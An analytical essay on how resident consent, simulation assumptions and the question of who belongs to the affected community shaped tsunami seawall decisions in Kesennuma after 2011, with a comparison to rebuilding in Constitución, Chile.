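Uranohama is the ferry port of Ōshima, an island that is part of Kesennuma. In July 2012 the prefecture proposed to ring it with a wall 7.8 m high. Most islanders thought this too high, but the prefecture wanted compelling reasons to change the plan. One public meeting after another ended in deadlock, with residents attacking the official in charge.

In June 2015 a roundtable of 20 people took over. Its members came from the island's development council, the tourism association, neighbourhood associations, parents of young children, the city and the prefecture. City staff prepared more than 100 pages of material, including simulations with and without a wall, which ordinary briefings had not offered. The group began each session by checking the minutes of the last one, to build on what it had settled. It even discussed whether the port needed a wall. Imakawa counts five meetings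 by December and notes that the prefecture was unusually willing to run new simulations to look for a lower wall height.

The resulting wall is 7.5 m high, 30 cm lower than the first design, and stands 30 m back from the water's edge. Earth and plants cover the side facing the bay, and the city raised the ground behind it for a visitors' centre. At the final public meeting in July 2017, residents stood up to thank the officials, and the audience applauded.

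Thirty centimetres was a small concession, and the islanders gained mostly in the wall's position and appearance. The result was a negotiated compromise, because the islanders accepted a wall that many had not wanted and the prefecture accepted a design it had resisted. The applause was reported by a local politician who was proud of the process, and it doesn't show how many residents agreed. But the meeting gave anyone who disliked the result a chance to object.

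### Private talks and public approval

The small group can't fully explain the better outcome on the island, because Koizumi had one too. But Koizumi's group started after the prefecture had fixed the wall's height and position, so it could negotiate only about the surroundings. The islanders were also largely united from the start and could bargain as one party. Koizumi's residents were divided, and a useful roundtable there would have needed to include opponents of the wall. Officials may also have learned from Koizumi. The local politician who described both cases believes that the distress there led them to involve residents more closely elsewhere.

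Two cases are too few to separate these causes. The range of open questions is the most convincing, because even a united group with excellent minutes achieves little if the other side isn't allowed to change what is in dispute. Kesennuma's inner harbour also got a lower wall only after officials had agreed to reconsider the design.

Small groups give up some openness. In Koizumi, most local members preferred closed sessions because they wanted to speak freely. This is a respectable reason, since people can try out a concession or change their minds more easily when their neighbours are not watching. But residents outside the room could not tell whether anyone had raised their objections. At the session on 1 July 2014, one member doubted that the minutes of a meeting of ordinary people were worth publishing, and the group decided to prepare a summary first and then discuss publication again.

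On Ōshima, the roundtable left the formal agreement to a public meeting. This is fair, provided the people at the meeting learn which options the group rejected and why, and can send the plan back. An AI planning advisor could probably do much of the secretariat's work in such talks, including preparing the papers and tracking settled points, but the willingness to move the wall would have to come from the prefecture.

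### A vote in Constitución

A vote reduces some of the guesswork about what residents' silence means. In February 2010 an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 100 people in Constitución, a city of almost 50,000 on the coast of central Chile. The architecture firm Elemental drew up the rebuilding plan with money from Arauco, a forestry company that was the city's main employer. According to the case study *Constitución, Chile*, Elemental ran an "open house" in the city centre where anyone could comment on the drafts, held regular public meetings and asked residents to rank the proposed projects.

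Residents also voted on La Poza, the riverside neighbourhood that suffered most. They could turn it into a forest that would weaken future waves, rebuild it behind a giant sea wall or leave the land empty. A majority chose the forest. The vote was advisory, and the central government made the final decision.

This was a better way of asking than Koizumi's, because people compared real alternatives before the government decided. But the case study doesn't report the turnout, so it is unclear how much of the city the majority represented. If one resident in ten had voted and 60 percent of them had chosen the forest, only 6 percent of the city would have actively supported it. That vote could be valid, but "residents agree" would be a poor description of it.

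The outcome was also very unequal. Fishermen from La Poza lost their homes near the river, and many poorer families ended up in the foothills on the far side of the city, where some people consider landslides as dangerous as the tsunami had been. There was a range of options for La Poza, but not everything was negotiable. Many residents wanted Arauco's pulp mill out of the city centre, but the company warned that it would move the mill to the south of the country, with massive job losses. The mill stayed, and Arauco agreed to reduce its smell and noise.

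### What an advisor can write under "residents agree"

A Forestry Agency table of sea defences in Kesennuma has a column for the date of agreement, which gives 15 March 2013 for the coast at Ozaki. An AI advisor that read the table would naturally conclude that the residents had agreed on that day. The record of the meeting shows only that about 30 residents of two districts attended a one-hour briefing on a single design, asked four questions and raised no recorded objection. The record includes no vote. Public bodies often need a short entry for each project, but including these details would add just one line and let readers judge the agreement for themselves.

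The entry has to state who was asked and how many of them took part. Which population they are supposed to represent is a separate and often disputed question, but nobody can discuss it without this information.

Any claim that residents agreed also has to state what they agreed to, in terms they would recognise on the ground. At Oda-no-hama, a beach on Ōshima, residents told officials in December 2013 that they wanted the wall back at its original height. Officials answered that they need not insist on a Level 1 wall if the district as a whole wanted the old one. The two sides later agreed on "original height", but they pictured different walls. The earthquake had lowered the ground, so a wall rebuilt to its old level would stand about a metre higher above the beach than before. When the prefecture invited bids in July 2015, residents objected that the wall would make it hard to reach the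 sand, and the prefecture withdrew the invitation.

The entry should list the alternatives because people rank only the options they know about. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers ranked small playgrounds first. Most didn't know what else they could have, and she suspected that they might have answered differently if they had known free health insurance was possible. In Koizumi, the entry for November 2013 would have to list one design, and the entry for May 2014 would list five cases.

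Sorting opinions into "for" and "against" hides the reasons and conditions behind them. At Tanaka-hama, also on Ōshima, the prefecture's summary of a 2013 meeting lists two opinions in favour of the wall. One was that the prefecture should build it as planned, and the other was that it should reconsider the height first. Hiromi Yamashita, an environmental sociologist, studies the reasons and conditions behind such labels in the Kesennuma seawall talks. In *Contributing to Future Cooperative Decision-Making by Residents and Governments* (2025), she points out that someone listed as "against" may be in favour if the builders change one feature. An advisor should record these conditions because they can be used to work out a compromise.

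It is hardest to tell whether residents have agreed when they say nothing. At a meeting about the Asahi waterfront in July 2014, someone proposed a survey on the type of wall. Officials explained why there was only room for a vertical one, and according to the prefecture's record, no one objected. The explanation may have convinced everyone, or people may have taken it to mean that the question was closed.

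Silence should sometimes count as agreement, because most people don't speak at meetings and requiring everyone's explicit consent would stop almost any project. It is decent evidence of acceptance when people knew the subject beforehand, understood that they could still change the plan and could object easily, for example in private. The meeting in Koizumi on 24 June 2012 failed at least the first of these conditions, since it was about debris. An advisor should therefore report separately how many people said yes, said no and said nothing, without adding the last group to either side. If the record doesn't contain these numbers, the advisor should enter "unknown".

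Finally, the entry should record why people agreed, because their reason can disappear. In November 2015 residents near the small harbour of Ōsawa accepted a 9.8 m wall meant to protect a railway line. The line ran about 15 m above the sea, and the railway company no longer planned to use that stretch. After Imakawa raised this in the city assembly, the city began to revise the plan, but some residents, who had only just agreed to the wall, asked the city to build it as planned.

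## Value choices inside technical assumptions

Officials in Kesennuma presented wall heights as the results of calculations, so residents who objected seemed to be disputing the science. But any calculation about a future tsunami depends on assumptions, and whoever chooses them has to decide which mistakes to guard against.

### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk makes value judgments part of science itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept weaker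 evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Rudner's argument applies to unbiased scientists too. Even with no stake in the result, they need a threshold for accepting a hypothesis, and the evidence alone can't set it.

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, extends the argument to earlier steps of research, such as choosing a method and recording data. Her example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined their livers after two years. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same liver slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. A scientist who can't tell whether a slide shows a tumour has to risk either counting too many, which could lead to needless regulation, or counting too few, which could leave people exposed to a carcinogen.

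Douglas does not treat values as evidence. Wanting to see the sea is no reason to believe that the next wave will be low, but it can be a reason to check whether the top metre of a wall is necessary. Fear of another disaster can likewise be a reason to keep that metre until there is very strong evidence that it isn't needed.

Scientists might avoid the choice by reporting how probable each outcome is, without accepting or rejecting any hypothesis, and leaving decision-makers to weigh the harms. This position is associated with Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. It would make the analyst neutral again, and a cautious town and a bold one could use the same probabilities.

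Rudner had already considered this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a hypothesis, that the probability has that value. Douglas agrees and adds that estimating uncertainty moves the value judgment to an earlier step, where people find it harder to discuss. Her practical reply is that scientists often can't say how much error an early choice introduced. For instance, studies of disease often rely on death certificates, which are sometimes wrong, and for rare diseases nobody knows how often.

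Rudner's reply seems too quick, because a person can be 70 percent confident of something without first settling a separate question about that 70 percent. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts the critics' objections to Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for policy advisors. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisors have to communicate their results.

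The form of expert advice matters in rebuilding because a wall has one height and a plot of land is either inside the hazard zone or outside it. Even if an expert had supplied a full set of probabilities, someone would have had to turn them into a wall height and a zone boundary before a family could learn whether it was allowed to build.

### The assumptions behind Kesennuma's walls

Engineers simulated the walls at high tide and the hazard zones at low tide, when the sea is more than a metre lower. A wall designed for high tide should still work if the wave comes at the worst moment, while the hazard simulation was meant to repeat the tsunami of March 2011, which arrived when the sea was lower. Assuming high tide gives more protection but makes the wall taller, which costs more and blocks more of the view. Assuming low tide makes the hazard zone smaller, so more families can rebuild where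 they lived, but some of them could flood if the next great tsunami comes at high tide.

Kesennuma's rule that even a centimetre of water put land in the zone had the opposite effect, tending to make the zone larger. Imakawa reports that Rikuzentakata, in Iwate, instead designated scattered individual plots whose owners wanted to sell.

A third simulation, for evacuation planning, was to use a sea level 151 cm higher than in March 2011 and assume that walls collapse once a wave flows over them, although the hazard simulation treats the same walls as staying up. This difference can be sensible, by Rudner's argument, because a person who wrongly believes that a wall will hold may die, while an unnecessary walk uphill is a minor inconvenience. Residents who saw only one of the maps could not tell that the other was based on a different assumption.

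Miyagi Prefecture also divided its coast into 22 stretches and set one wall height for each, as it told its environmental advisers in May 2012. On one stretch of the Karakuwa peninsula, it simulated the tsunami of 1896, its model for a Level 1 wave, at eight places. The results ranged from 6.6 m at Tsurugaura to 8.9 m at Moune and Kosaba. The prefecture took the highest result, added a metre of freeboard (a safety margin above the expected water level) and planned a height of 9.9 m for the whole stretch. Shibitachi's own result was 7.5 m, so the same method applied there alone would have given it a wall of 8.5 m.

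The prefecture defended the single height as a way to guarantee consistent safety. The aim is reasonable, but equal heights gave unequal margins: 1 m at Moune, 2.4 m at Shibitachi and 3.3 m at Tsurugaura. Someone who distrusts simulations might want the largest margin everywhere. That choice depends on how much risk to accept, which the simulation doesn't determine.

On the other side of the peninsula, the prefecture treated the 1896 tsunami as Level 2. Its simulation of that tsunami had produced an 18 m wave at Baba, higher than the traces left in 2011, so it planned an 11.3 m wall based on the 1933 tsunami instead. The 18 m result may well have been a good reason to doubt the model or to reject the wall it implied. But Imakawa notes that officials didn't explain this to residents, and that they had described the 1896 tsunami as Level 1.

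These details come from data that the citizens' study group obtained in September 2013 and put online. Twenty-nine people, many of them in business, had founded the group in August 2012. It held 13 meetings by mid-October. The speakers included professors of engineering and disaster prevention, and some meetings drew more than 200 people. The founders said they did not oppose walls as such. When the group obtained the data, the heights had been public for two years and the hazard zone had been in force for 14 months.

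Shibitachi's residents used the data to make a new argument. In December 2013 they asked for a 5 m wall, based on a 4 m trace of the 1896 tsunami recorded in the town's history plus a metre of freeboard. The prefecture answered that the height also had to allow for water piling up against the wall. Its method added the water that would have flowed inland to the seaward side, so the result depended on the shape of the land behind the wall. In March 2014 the governor accepted 7.5 m as the lower limit for discussion, which meant both the uniform height and the freeboard were open to change.

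At Oda-no-hama, a mistake in the inputs changed the wall. When the city drew the hazard zone, it assumed that the prefecture would restore the low wall that had stood there. The prefecture then announced an 11.8 m wall, and nobody updated the zone. In December 2013 the city argued that the tall wall was unnecessary because the zone already assumed the low one. The prefecture's own explanation showed that the tall wall would protect no houses and would hardly reduce flooding in a Level 2 tsunami. Officials replied that a car might be passing on the road behind it, but they gave way in February 2014, and the estimated cost fell from ¥3 billion to ¥800 million. In Himon, a similar mistake had enlarged the area where people could not build. Residents could therefore gain or lose from an error they knew nothing about.

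### The inner harbour

Naiwan, the old harbour district, had no seawall before 2011. Residents feared that the planned one would cut the town off from the sea. Over the next two and a half years, their council, the city and the prefecture worked through the assumptions behind it.

The documents give the wall's height either above mean sea level in Tokyo Bay, as engineers measure it, or above the ground, which is the part a person in the town sees. The ground behind the planned wall was about 1.8 m above sea level, so a 6.2 m wall would have stood 4.4 m above it. The table covers the Uomachi side of the harbour, where the visible height fell the most. It combines Miyagi Prefecture's chronology with the heights above ground in a study by Takada and Nagahama (2020) of Kyushu University.

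| Date | Change | Fixed wall above sea level (m) | Height seen from the town (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | First plan | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| December 2012 | New simulation with the quay modelled accurately | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| October 2013 | One stretch of shore left without a wall | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| January 2014 | Flap gates in place of the top metre | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| February 2014 | Land behind raised to 2.8 m | 4.1 | 1.3 |

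The first reduction came from better modelling. In October 2012 the council asked for a uniform height of 5 m in the inner part of the bay. The prefecture reran the simulation with the exact position of the wall along a nearby U-shaped quay. Less of the wave was reflected, and the necessary height fell by a metre. Residents still did not agree to the plan.

The next change involved a judgment about what to protect. Nobody was going to live on part of the Minatomachi shore, so the prefecture agreed to leave it without a wall. Water could spread out there, which lowered the wave elsewhere by 10 cm.

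The flap gates lie flat on top of the wall until rising water floats them upright. The prefecture allowed them only in place of the metre of freeboard. The barrier reaches 5.1 m when the gates rise, but if they jam, the fixed wall still matches the simulated Level 1 wave, with no margin. Residents and officials had in effect accepted less certain protection in exchange for a view of the sea.

The gates also cost more than an ordinary wall. The Reconstruction Agency reports that officials judged the expense reasonable because a solid wall would likely affect the economy of the city centre. Governor Murai said he would allow the gates only in very limited areas, considering how densely people were concentrated there. Residents of a small fishing harbour could value their view just as much and still not qualify for gates.

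In the last step, the wall stayed the same, and the city raised the ground behind it by another metre. On the Minamimachi side, the fixed wall remained 5.1 m high, but designers hid most of the concrete behind a planted slope and public buildings.

The visible height of the planned wall at Uomachi fell by 3.1 m. The new simulations and the open stretch accounted for 1.1 m of this, and the gates and the raised land for the other 2 m. Readers can easily miss this when an account gives only one measure. Kërçuku and Abe describe a planned wall of 4.4 m that became a "1.3-meter-high seawall", although both figures are heights above the ground in the town. Abe coordinated the council, so the slip doesn't come from unfamiliarity with the case. An AI advisor that took 1.3 m from their article and entered it in a flood model as the height above sea level would leave out most of the wall. The planned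 visible height later fell to 1.08 m when the prefecture took account of ground that had risen since the earthquake. In 2018, a construction error of the same 22 cm started a new dispute.

### What was fixed and what was negotiable

In 2012 both the city and the prefecture treated the wall heights as fixed. At a meeting in Naiwan in September 2013, the governor conceded that he had caused some misunderstanding. He had meant that the standard, protection from a Level 1 tsunami, could not change, but that a wall's position and design could. He said he would try to lower the wall where possible.

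The standard held throughout the talks. The position of the wall, the need for one on every stretch, the form of the freeboard and the level of the ground were all negotiable, and so was the wall's height, which depended on them. The first simulation had represented the shape of the quay too roughly. Correcting it was not a matter for negotiation, because residents would have been entitled to the correction even if everyone had wanted a tall wall.

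Officials also rejected some proposals and did not reverse those decisions. The city had run a design competition for the harbour, and the winning entry proposed a breakwater of steel tubes that would rise from the seabed. The governor rejected it because of its cost and short life, and because a single tube that failed to rise could cause great damage. The council later proposed a fixed breakwater at the mouth of the bay, which would have allowed a slightly lower wall. The prefecture rejected this because it might pollute the bay. Both decisions may have been right, but a flood model could not settle them, because they required someone to weigh a small risk of failure, or the quality of the water, against the view from the town.

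Naiwan had unusual advantages. According to the Reconstruction Agency, the city acted as the council's secretariat, architects and engineers helped the council, and officials repeated the simulations for different layouts. Three years after the disaster, Naiwan was also the only part of Kesennuma where the city had not designated a hazard zone. Elsewhere, a change to the wall could affect a zone that had already been legally designated. *Consensus Building Process of the Seawall Plan in the Inner Port Area* (Abe, 2017) describes workshops in which the council used models to develop its own alternative. Abe explains in his thesis that the council timed its four sets of proposals to come before official decisions that would be hard to reverse. Some assumptions were fixed in other districts only because officials had already based other decisions on them.

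### Ōya beach

At Ōya, in the south of the city, planners moved the wall without changing its height. Before the tsunami, about 70,000 people a year came to swim at Ōya's kilometre-long beach. The first plan put a 9.8 m wall, 40 to 50 m wide at the base, on what was left of the sand. Officials proposed to bring in new sand but could not promise that all of it would stay.

The wall's position followed from the shore's administrative classification. The central part was a forestry coast, where a wall's purpose is to protect the coastal forest. Under the disaster-repair rules, the wall could not extend beyond the forest strip, so the Forestry Agency planned it on the seaward side. By November 2012, 1,324 people had signed a petition to halt the plan, in a district of about 3,700.

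That September, Governor Murai told a prefectural assembly committee that saving the beach would be very difficult. A railway and a national highway ran only 20 to 30 m behind the shore, and moving the wall would take great determination and funding. Later that month he said he had told his staff to look for ways to keep the beaches, so he had been describing an obstacle more than refusing.

The authorities agreed to transfer the central stretch from the Forestry Agency to the prefecture. This made the work a new project instead of a repair, and the forest strip no longer limited where the wall could stand. The prefecture's first new layout would have kept a beach 66 m wide at low tide. But residents also wanted the highway raised so that people could see the sea from it, and by March 2014 the talks had stalled.

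Masahiro Sugawara, a city official who worked on the plan, has described the reasoning that ended the deadlock. Residents wanted the 2.8 hectares of sand they had before the tsunami, so the wall had to move inland. The wall would then occupy the site of a popular roadside shop and rest area, which had to move behind the highway. There was no room there for both the shop and a diverted highway, so the highway had to stay where it was and be raised to the height of the wall. Access ramps from a raised highway would use up the land behind it, so the land had to be raised too. A committee of 30 residents, most of them in their twenties to forties, had asked for much the same arrangement in August 2015.

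Once everyone treated the size of the beach as a requirement, it worked like the hard constraints in Yang and colleagues' formula. In July 2016 Miyagi Prefecture compared four layouts, each based on 2.8 hectares of sand. In the first plan, the forest strip had been the constraint, and the beach got whatever space remained. The engineering was no easier in 2016 than in 2012, but its aim had changed.

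When officials presented the plan to 55 residents, one thanked them for their work but asked why the Forestry Agency was not trying to preserve an ancient dune beside the harbour, according to the agency's record. The builders later covered the wall there with sand from the dune. The beach reopened in July 2021, nine years after residents began collecting signatures.

In July 2026 Miyagi Prefecture designated a strip of the restored beach, 550.6 m long and 35 m wide, as a coastal protection facility. The sand weakens ordinary waves and protects the foot of the wall. The first plan had treated the beach as a place to build a defence, but the prefecture now counts it as part of the defence.

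### How well walls protect

Evidence can partly answer how much safety a town gives up by building a lower wall. A wall stops water that is lower than its top, but it may also make people feel safe enough to build behind it or to stay at home. *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Seawalls and Coastal Forests* (Nateghi, Bricker and colleagues, 2016) looked for both effects in Iwate and Miyagi, where major tsunamis struck in 1896, 1933, 1960 and 2011. It used a random forest, which combines many decision trees to find patterns that a straight line would miss.

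Walls higher than 5 m were associated with modestly less destruction. According to Purdue University's *Nateghi collaborates on tsunami study*, an additional 10 m of height, more than the entire height of the wall at Ōya, was associated with a destruction rate about 5 to 6 percent lower. Small walls made property damage worse, and Jeremy Bricker, one of the researchers, said in a Tohoku University statement that planners must take this into account. He thought walls might have led some people to build in dangerous places but were unlikely to have directly hampered evacuation.

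The extent of flooding was critical for both deaths and damage, so Nateghi and colleagues suggest that raised ground and several lines of defence could help considerably. Areas with more coastal forest also had fewer deaths and less destruction. The forest may have weakened the waves or occupied land where people would otherwise have built houses. The findings about walls are also associations, and towns with tall walls may differ from other towns in other ways.

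The 5 m mark describes a pattern across two prefectures and shouldn't be read as a design rule. Naiwan's barrier is just above the mark with the gates up and below it with the gates down, but the pattern doesn't establish what would happen in one harbour. The data also end in 2011, before Japan built its present walls, which are designed to hold for longer when water flows over them.

The results fit what Imakawa reported from Kesennuma, where completing every planned Level 1 wall would shrink the area flooded by a Level 2 tsunami by only a fifth. They weaken the case for very tall walls as a defence against a tsunami like the one in March 2011, though the walls are mainly meant to stop smaller, more frequent waves. On Tanaka-hama, next to Oda-no-hama, the prefecture replaced a planned 11.8 m wall with a low wall and a raised road, with an earth bank behind them. The study offers some support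 for that kind of design. But someone who considers even a small reduction in deaths worth almost any expense could accept these findings and still ask for the tall wall.

### What an AI advisor should expose

An AI advisor that writes "a 5.1 m wall is sufficient" has accepted a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. It has decided that the evidence is strong enough and the remaining risk small enough, and a reader can't tell on what basis. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make and those they might have made instead. For a planning advisor, this would mean listing each important assumption, who chose it and how the plan changes if it moves. Entries for Kesennuma could have looked like this:

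| Assumption | Who chose it | What changes if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| All walls on a stretch of coast have the same height | Prefecture | Shibitachi's wall could be 8.5 m instead of 9.9 m |
| Rough position of the wall along Naiwan's quay | Prefecture | With the exact position, the wall falls from 6.2 to 5.2 m |
| Ōya's wall stays within the forest strip | Forestry Agency, under repair rules | A wall further inland leaves room for the beach |
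| One centimetre of water puts a plot in the hazard zone | City | A higher threshold makes the zone smaller; the area still has to be calculated |
| The old, low wall stands at Oda-no-hama | City, from an outdated plan | An 11.8 m wall hardly reduces Level 2 flooding |

Residents can use the names in the middle column to see whom to approach. People in Ōya could have argued with the prefecture's engineers about sand for years without addressing the rule that kept the wall on the beach.

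Filling in the last column takes new simulations. When the council in Naiwan asked for a lower wall, the prefecture needed about two months to respond with a new result. An AI advisor may be most useful if it could set up and run many variations quickly, because a council could then find out which assumptions matter before anyone bases a hazard zone or a housing plan on them.

A flood model has too many settings for anyone to read about, so the advisor has to select which ones to list. Douglas's point about pushing the value judgment back a step applies to that selection as well. A sensible rule would be to show any assumption that could plausibly move a home into or out of the hazard zone, or change the wall by an amount people would notice from the street. In a cost comparison, the rate at which planners discount future losses would qualify too. Anyone affected should be able to ask for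 a variation that the advisor left out.

Reopening assumptions can also delay rebuilding. In August 2013 the governor warned that redoing the tsunami simulations would mean reviewing every seawall plan while people were waiting for homes. His concern was reasonable for assumptions that many districts shared. The prefecture could correct the quay in Naiwan without affecting anyone else, but if it had replaced the 1896 tsunami as the Level 1 wave for one harbour, residents of other harbours could fairly have asked for the same. An advisor should therefore also show which other districts a change would affect.

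## Who belongs to the affected community

Even when an advisor can show which districts a change would affect, someone still has to decide which of them get a say. Residents can vote on the height of a wall only after someone has decided who may vote. They can't decide that by voting too, because they would first have to decide who may take part in that vote, and so on. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and Frederick Whelan set it out in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983).

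Most elections don't raise the question of who belongs, because they use town or national boundaries that were set long ago and that few people dispute. No established boundary defines who should have a say over a seawall. At Naiwan, the prefecture was building the wall in a city's harbour, in front of one district, and partly for people who only worked there or passed through.

### Four answers

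One answer is that the people who must obey a decision should have a say in it. This explains well why citizens vote for those who make their laws, and it clearly covers a family barred from rebuilding in the hazard zone. But it would leave out an innkeeper whose guests lose their sea view to a new wall, since the innkeeper has no new rule to obey. Read strictly, it would also include a tourist who has to obey the road signs during construction.

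The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that we accept territory as a basis for voting mainly because people who live near one another tend to affect one another's interests, so the right to vote should depend on whose interests are affected.

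Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what is decided. A wall on the beach affects swimmers, while a wall further inland affects the owners of the land there. Nobody can list the people affected until the decision has been made, which is too late to ask them. Goodin concluded that giving a say to everyone affected means including everyone whom any possible option might affect, and he accepted that this could be nearly everyone in the world. Since that is impractical, he also considered keeping the electorate small but limiting what it may do to outsiders, or making it compensate them.

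The community affected by a seawall includes more than the people who live beside it. In Kesennuma, seawalls also affected where families well back from the shore could live. Governor Murai took an even broader view. In August 2012 he argued that somebody visiting from inland might be on the coast when the next tsunami came, and in April 2013 he said that walls were not only for people who live beside the sea, since the last tsunami had struck people 5 km away.

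The standard objection is that being affected does not always earn a person a say. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them deeply, but none of them gets a vote on it. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed giving people power in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. This is attractive for a decision about a wall, but someone has to measure the stakes, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own.

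Landowners have a more definite claim, because the wall may stand on their property and they can't take their land with them if they leave. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the United States Supreme Court allowed a California water district to give votes only to landowners, in proportion to the value of their land. The majority reasoned that the district had a narrow purpose and charged its costs to the land. The dissenting judges answered that floods also reach tenants and farm workers. They described a flood in 1969 when the board shelved a plan to divert water towards land that one large company leased. That company could elect most of the board's members. In Kesennuma, a similar rule would have excluded renters.

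Finally, the people who pay could decide, but they have a much better claim to set a budget than to choose how a district spends it. They can fairly object to unlimited spending on one harbour when other towns need money too. National taxpayers financed much of the rebuilding, though, and most of them will never see the walls. If they made the decision, a town too poor to pay for its own defences would also have little say in how those defences were designed.

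None of these answers works for every question about a wall. Landowners should have a strong say in whether their land is used for the wall, and the people who live and work behind it should have a strong say in what it looks like. This division doesn't work when a single question involves money, land and the view, as happened in Naiwan in 2018.

### The 22 cm dispute

The dispute began with the last change to the harbour wall, a 22 cm reduction to account for ground that had risen since the earthquake. According to Miyagi Prefecture's record of the talks, the prefecture agreed to the reduction in March 2017 at the community council's request.

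The contractor then built part of the wall without the reduction. Miyagi Prefecture's *魚町防潮堤工事の施工ミスに至った原因と経過(2)* traces the error to a drawing that mixed heights measured from the old and the new survey benchmarks. A prefectural official noticed one of the mistakes and emailed the design firm, which overlooked the message. The official's superiors did not receive a copy, and another official took over the job on 1 April. The contractor missed an inspection that could have revealed the error, and the prefecture did not ask for it. Staff confirmed the extra height on 6 March 2018, and the deputy governor told the council about it on 9 April.

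About half of the wall, 160 of 312 m, was complete. The prefecture offered three remedies, including rebuilding that part and leaving it as it was. Three briefings in early May drew a total attendance of 76, and ten people gave an opinion. The council's chair, the city and the prefecture then agreed to survey the rights-holders, the people with rights to land behind the wall. City and prefectural staff questioned them between 8 and 11 May.

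According to Miyagi Prefecture's chronology of the dispute, officials showed the council the survey results as graphs on 14 May. One member objected to how the prefecture had done the survey, and the council asked for the figures in a table. At the next session, on 18 May, some rights-holders submitted a request to rebuild, officials presented the table, and the council chose rebuilding. Governor Murai, who had come to apologise for the error, then announced that the wall would stay as built.

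He gave several reasons. Rebuilding would take time, because removing the delicate flap gates for reuse would need great skill and a new contract, which might attract no bidders. It would cost ¥200 million to ¥300 million. The firms responsible and the prefecture's taxpayers would each pay a share, and he doubted that taxpayers would understand spending money to make a wall less protective. He had also weighed the cost against other work, such as counselling for survivors. Lastly, 22 rights-holders had accepted the wall as it was. He took seriously the criticism that the survey had been done incorrectly, but did not believe that all 22 had answered by mistake. He referred to a "silent majority" when he spoke to reporters afterwards.

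His case deserves more sympathy than the phrase suggests. The whole prefecture had elected him, and he had to consider what else the money could pay for. The extra height was also a smaller change than it seems. The city had not adjusted its planned ground level for the uplift, so the wall as built would stand 1.3 m above the raised plots, according to the prefecture's drawing of the error. The council had accepted that visible height in 2014, so residents were keeping the original compromise but losing an improvement they had won in 2017.

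The count was the weakest part of his case. The chronology reports the 22 acceptances but not how many rights-holders staff questioned. Twenty-two would be a clear majority of 30 but a minority of 80. In either case, the survey could not show a silent majority in the district or the prefecture, because it covered only people with rights to land behind the wall.

In its statement of 7 August, the council complained that nobody could tell whether the governor meant a silent majority of the council or of the city. It also objected that the prefecture had made every earlier agreement about the harbour with the council but now invoked everyone in Miyagi, which made a few people in Naiwan look selfish. The council had said repeatedly that the matter was not about numbers, yet the prefecture was still announcing counts of landowners' opinions to the press.

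The disagreement is about whether the prefecture faced a new decision in May 2018 or only had to carry out an old one. If the decision was new, taxpayers' opinions matter, and so does the fact that half the wall already existed. If the prefecture was carrying out an agreement, it owed the council the wall it had promised, and asking more people could not remove that obligation. Similarly, a builder who puts a window in the wrong place can't poll the neighbours about whether to move it, but can offer the customer something else of similar value, which the customer may refuse.

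The council had the better argument on this point. The prefecture could have argued in 2012 that all of Miyagi should decide the wall's height, but it negotiated with the council and relied on the council's consent when it started building. If the stronger party can change whose views count after getting an unwelcome answer, it can choose the result. In June, the mayor and the city assembly, who represent far more people than the council does, also asked the prefecture to base construction on agreement with residents.

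Still, the council was only part of the district. The Reconstruction Agency counts 37 members, including the heads of neighbourhood associations, residents those heads had named, and local businesses. A shop assistant renting a room in Naiwan might have had no say in choosing any of them. The prefecture would have had good reason to raise this before making the agreement.

On 22 June the prefecture proposed to raise the road and the building plots by 22 cm instead, which would bring the wall's visible height back down. The council thought this worth considering and let officials explain it to landowners. In July it declined the plan for the time being because some landowners still wanted the wall rebuilt. The council had chosen rebuilding even though some rights-holders were content with the existing wall, so it required more consent for the substitute than for rebuilding. That is reasonable,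 because rebuilding was what the prefecture had promised.

Raising the land would also have put other people at a disadvantage. Officials had said it would delay the handover of plots by about two weeks, but the council did not trust them to keep to that. At one place the drop between road and plot would reach 75 cm. Some neighbours would have a new step at their boundary, and the council feared this would divide the district. In his reply of 14 August, the governor apologised for his remarks and offered to avoid any delay, pay for extra retaining walls and adjust individual plots on request. He pointed out that the city's own plan already included a drop of 70 cm at what he took to be the same place.

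The prefecture's chronology ends on 27 August, when officials were explaining the improved offer to rights-holders. A week later, in an open letter to the people of Miyagi, Murai wrote that residents had been criticized undeservedly. He said it was natural for them to want the wall rebuilt, blamed the prefecture for the misunderstanding, and thought that publishing the history of the dispute sooner might have prevented the criticism. People elsewhere in Miyagi had judged a request to spend their taxes on 22 cm without knowing about the years of bargaining or who had made the mistake. A survey of the whole prefecture in May would have collected many opinions formed without that knowledge.

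### Ozaki

At Ozaki, about 30 people, mostly landowners, attended a briefing in March 2013, where they approved the position and height of a 7.2 m wall and agreed to let surveyors onto the land. All of them were moving away, many through collective relocation. The city intended to buy all the land in the district and turn it into a green buffer against tsunamis, so nobody would live directly behind the wall.

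The officials asked the right people if ownership decides who belongs to the community. They needed the owners' land, and the owners had the right to decide whether surveyors could enter it. But once the owners had sold and moved away, they would have little reason to care how the shore looked or how people reached the water. The wall mattered more to people still using the area, such as fishers at the harbour and workers at the seafood-processing plants further back. Local critics thought a bank along the railway could have protected the plants.

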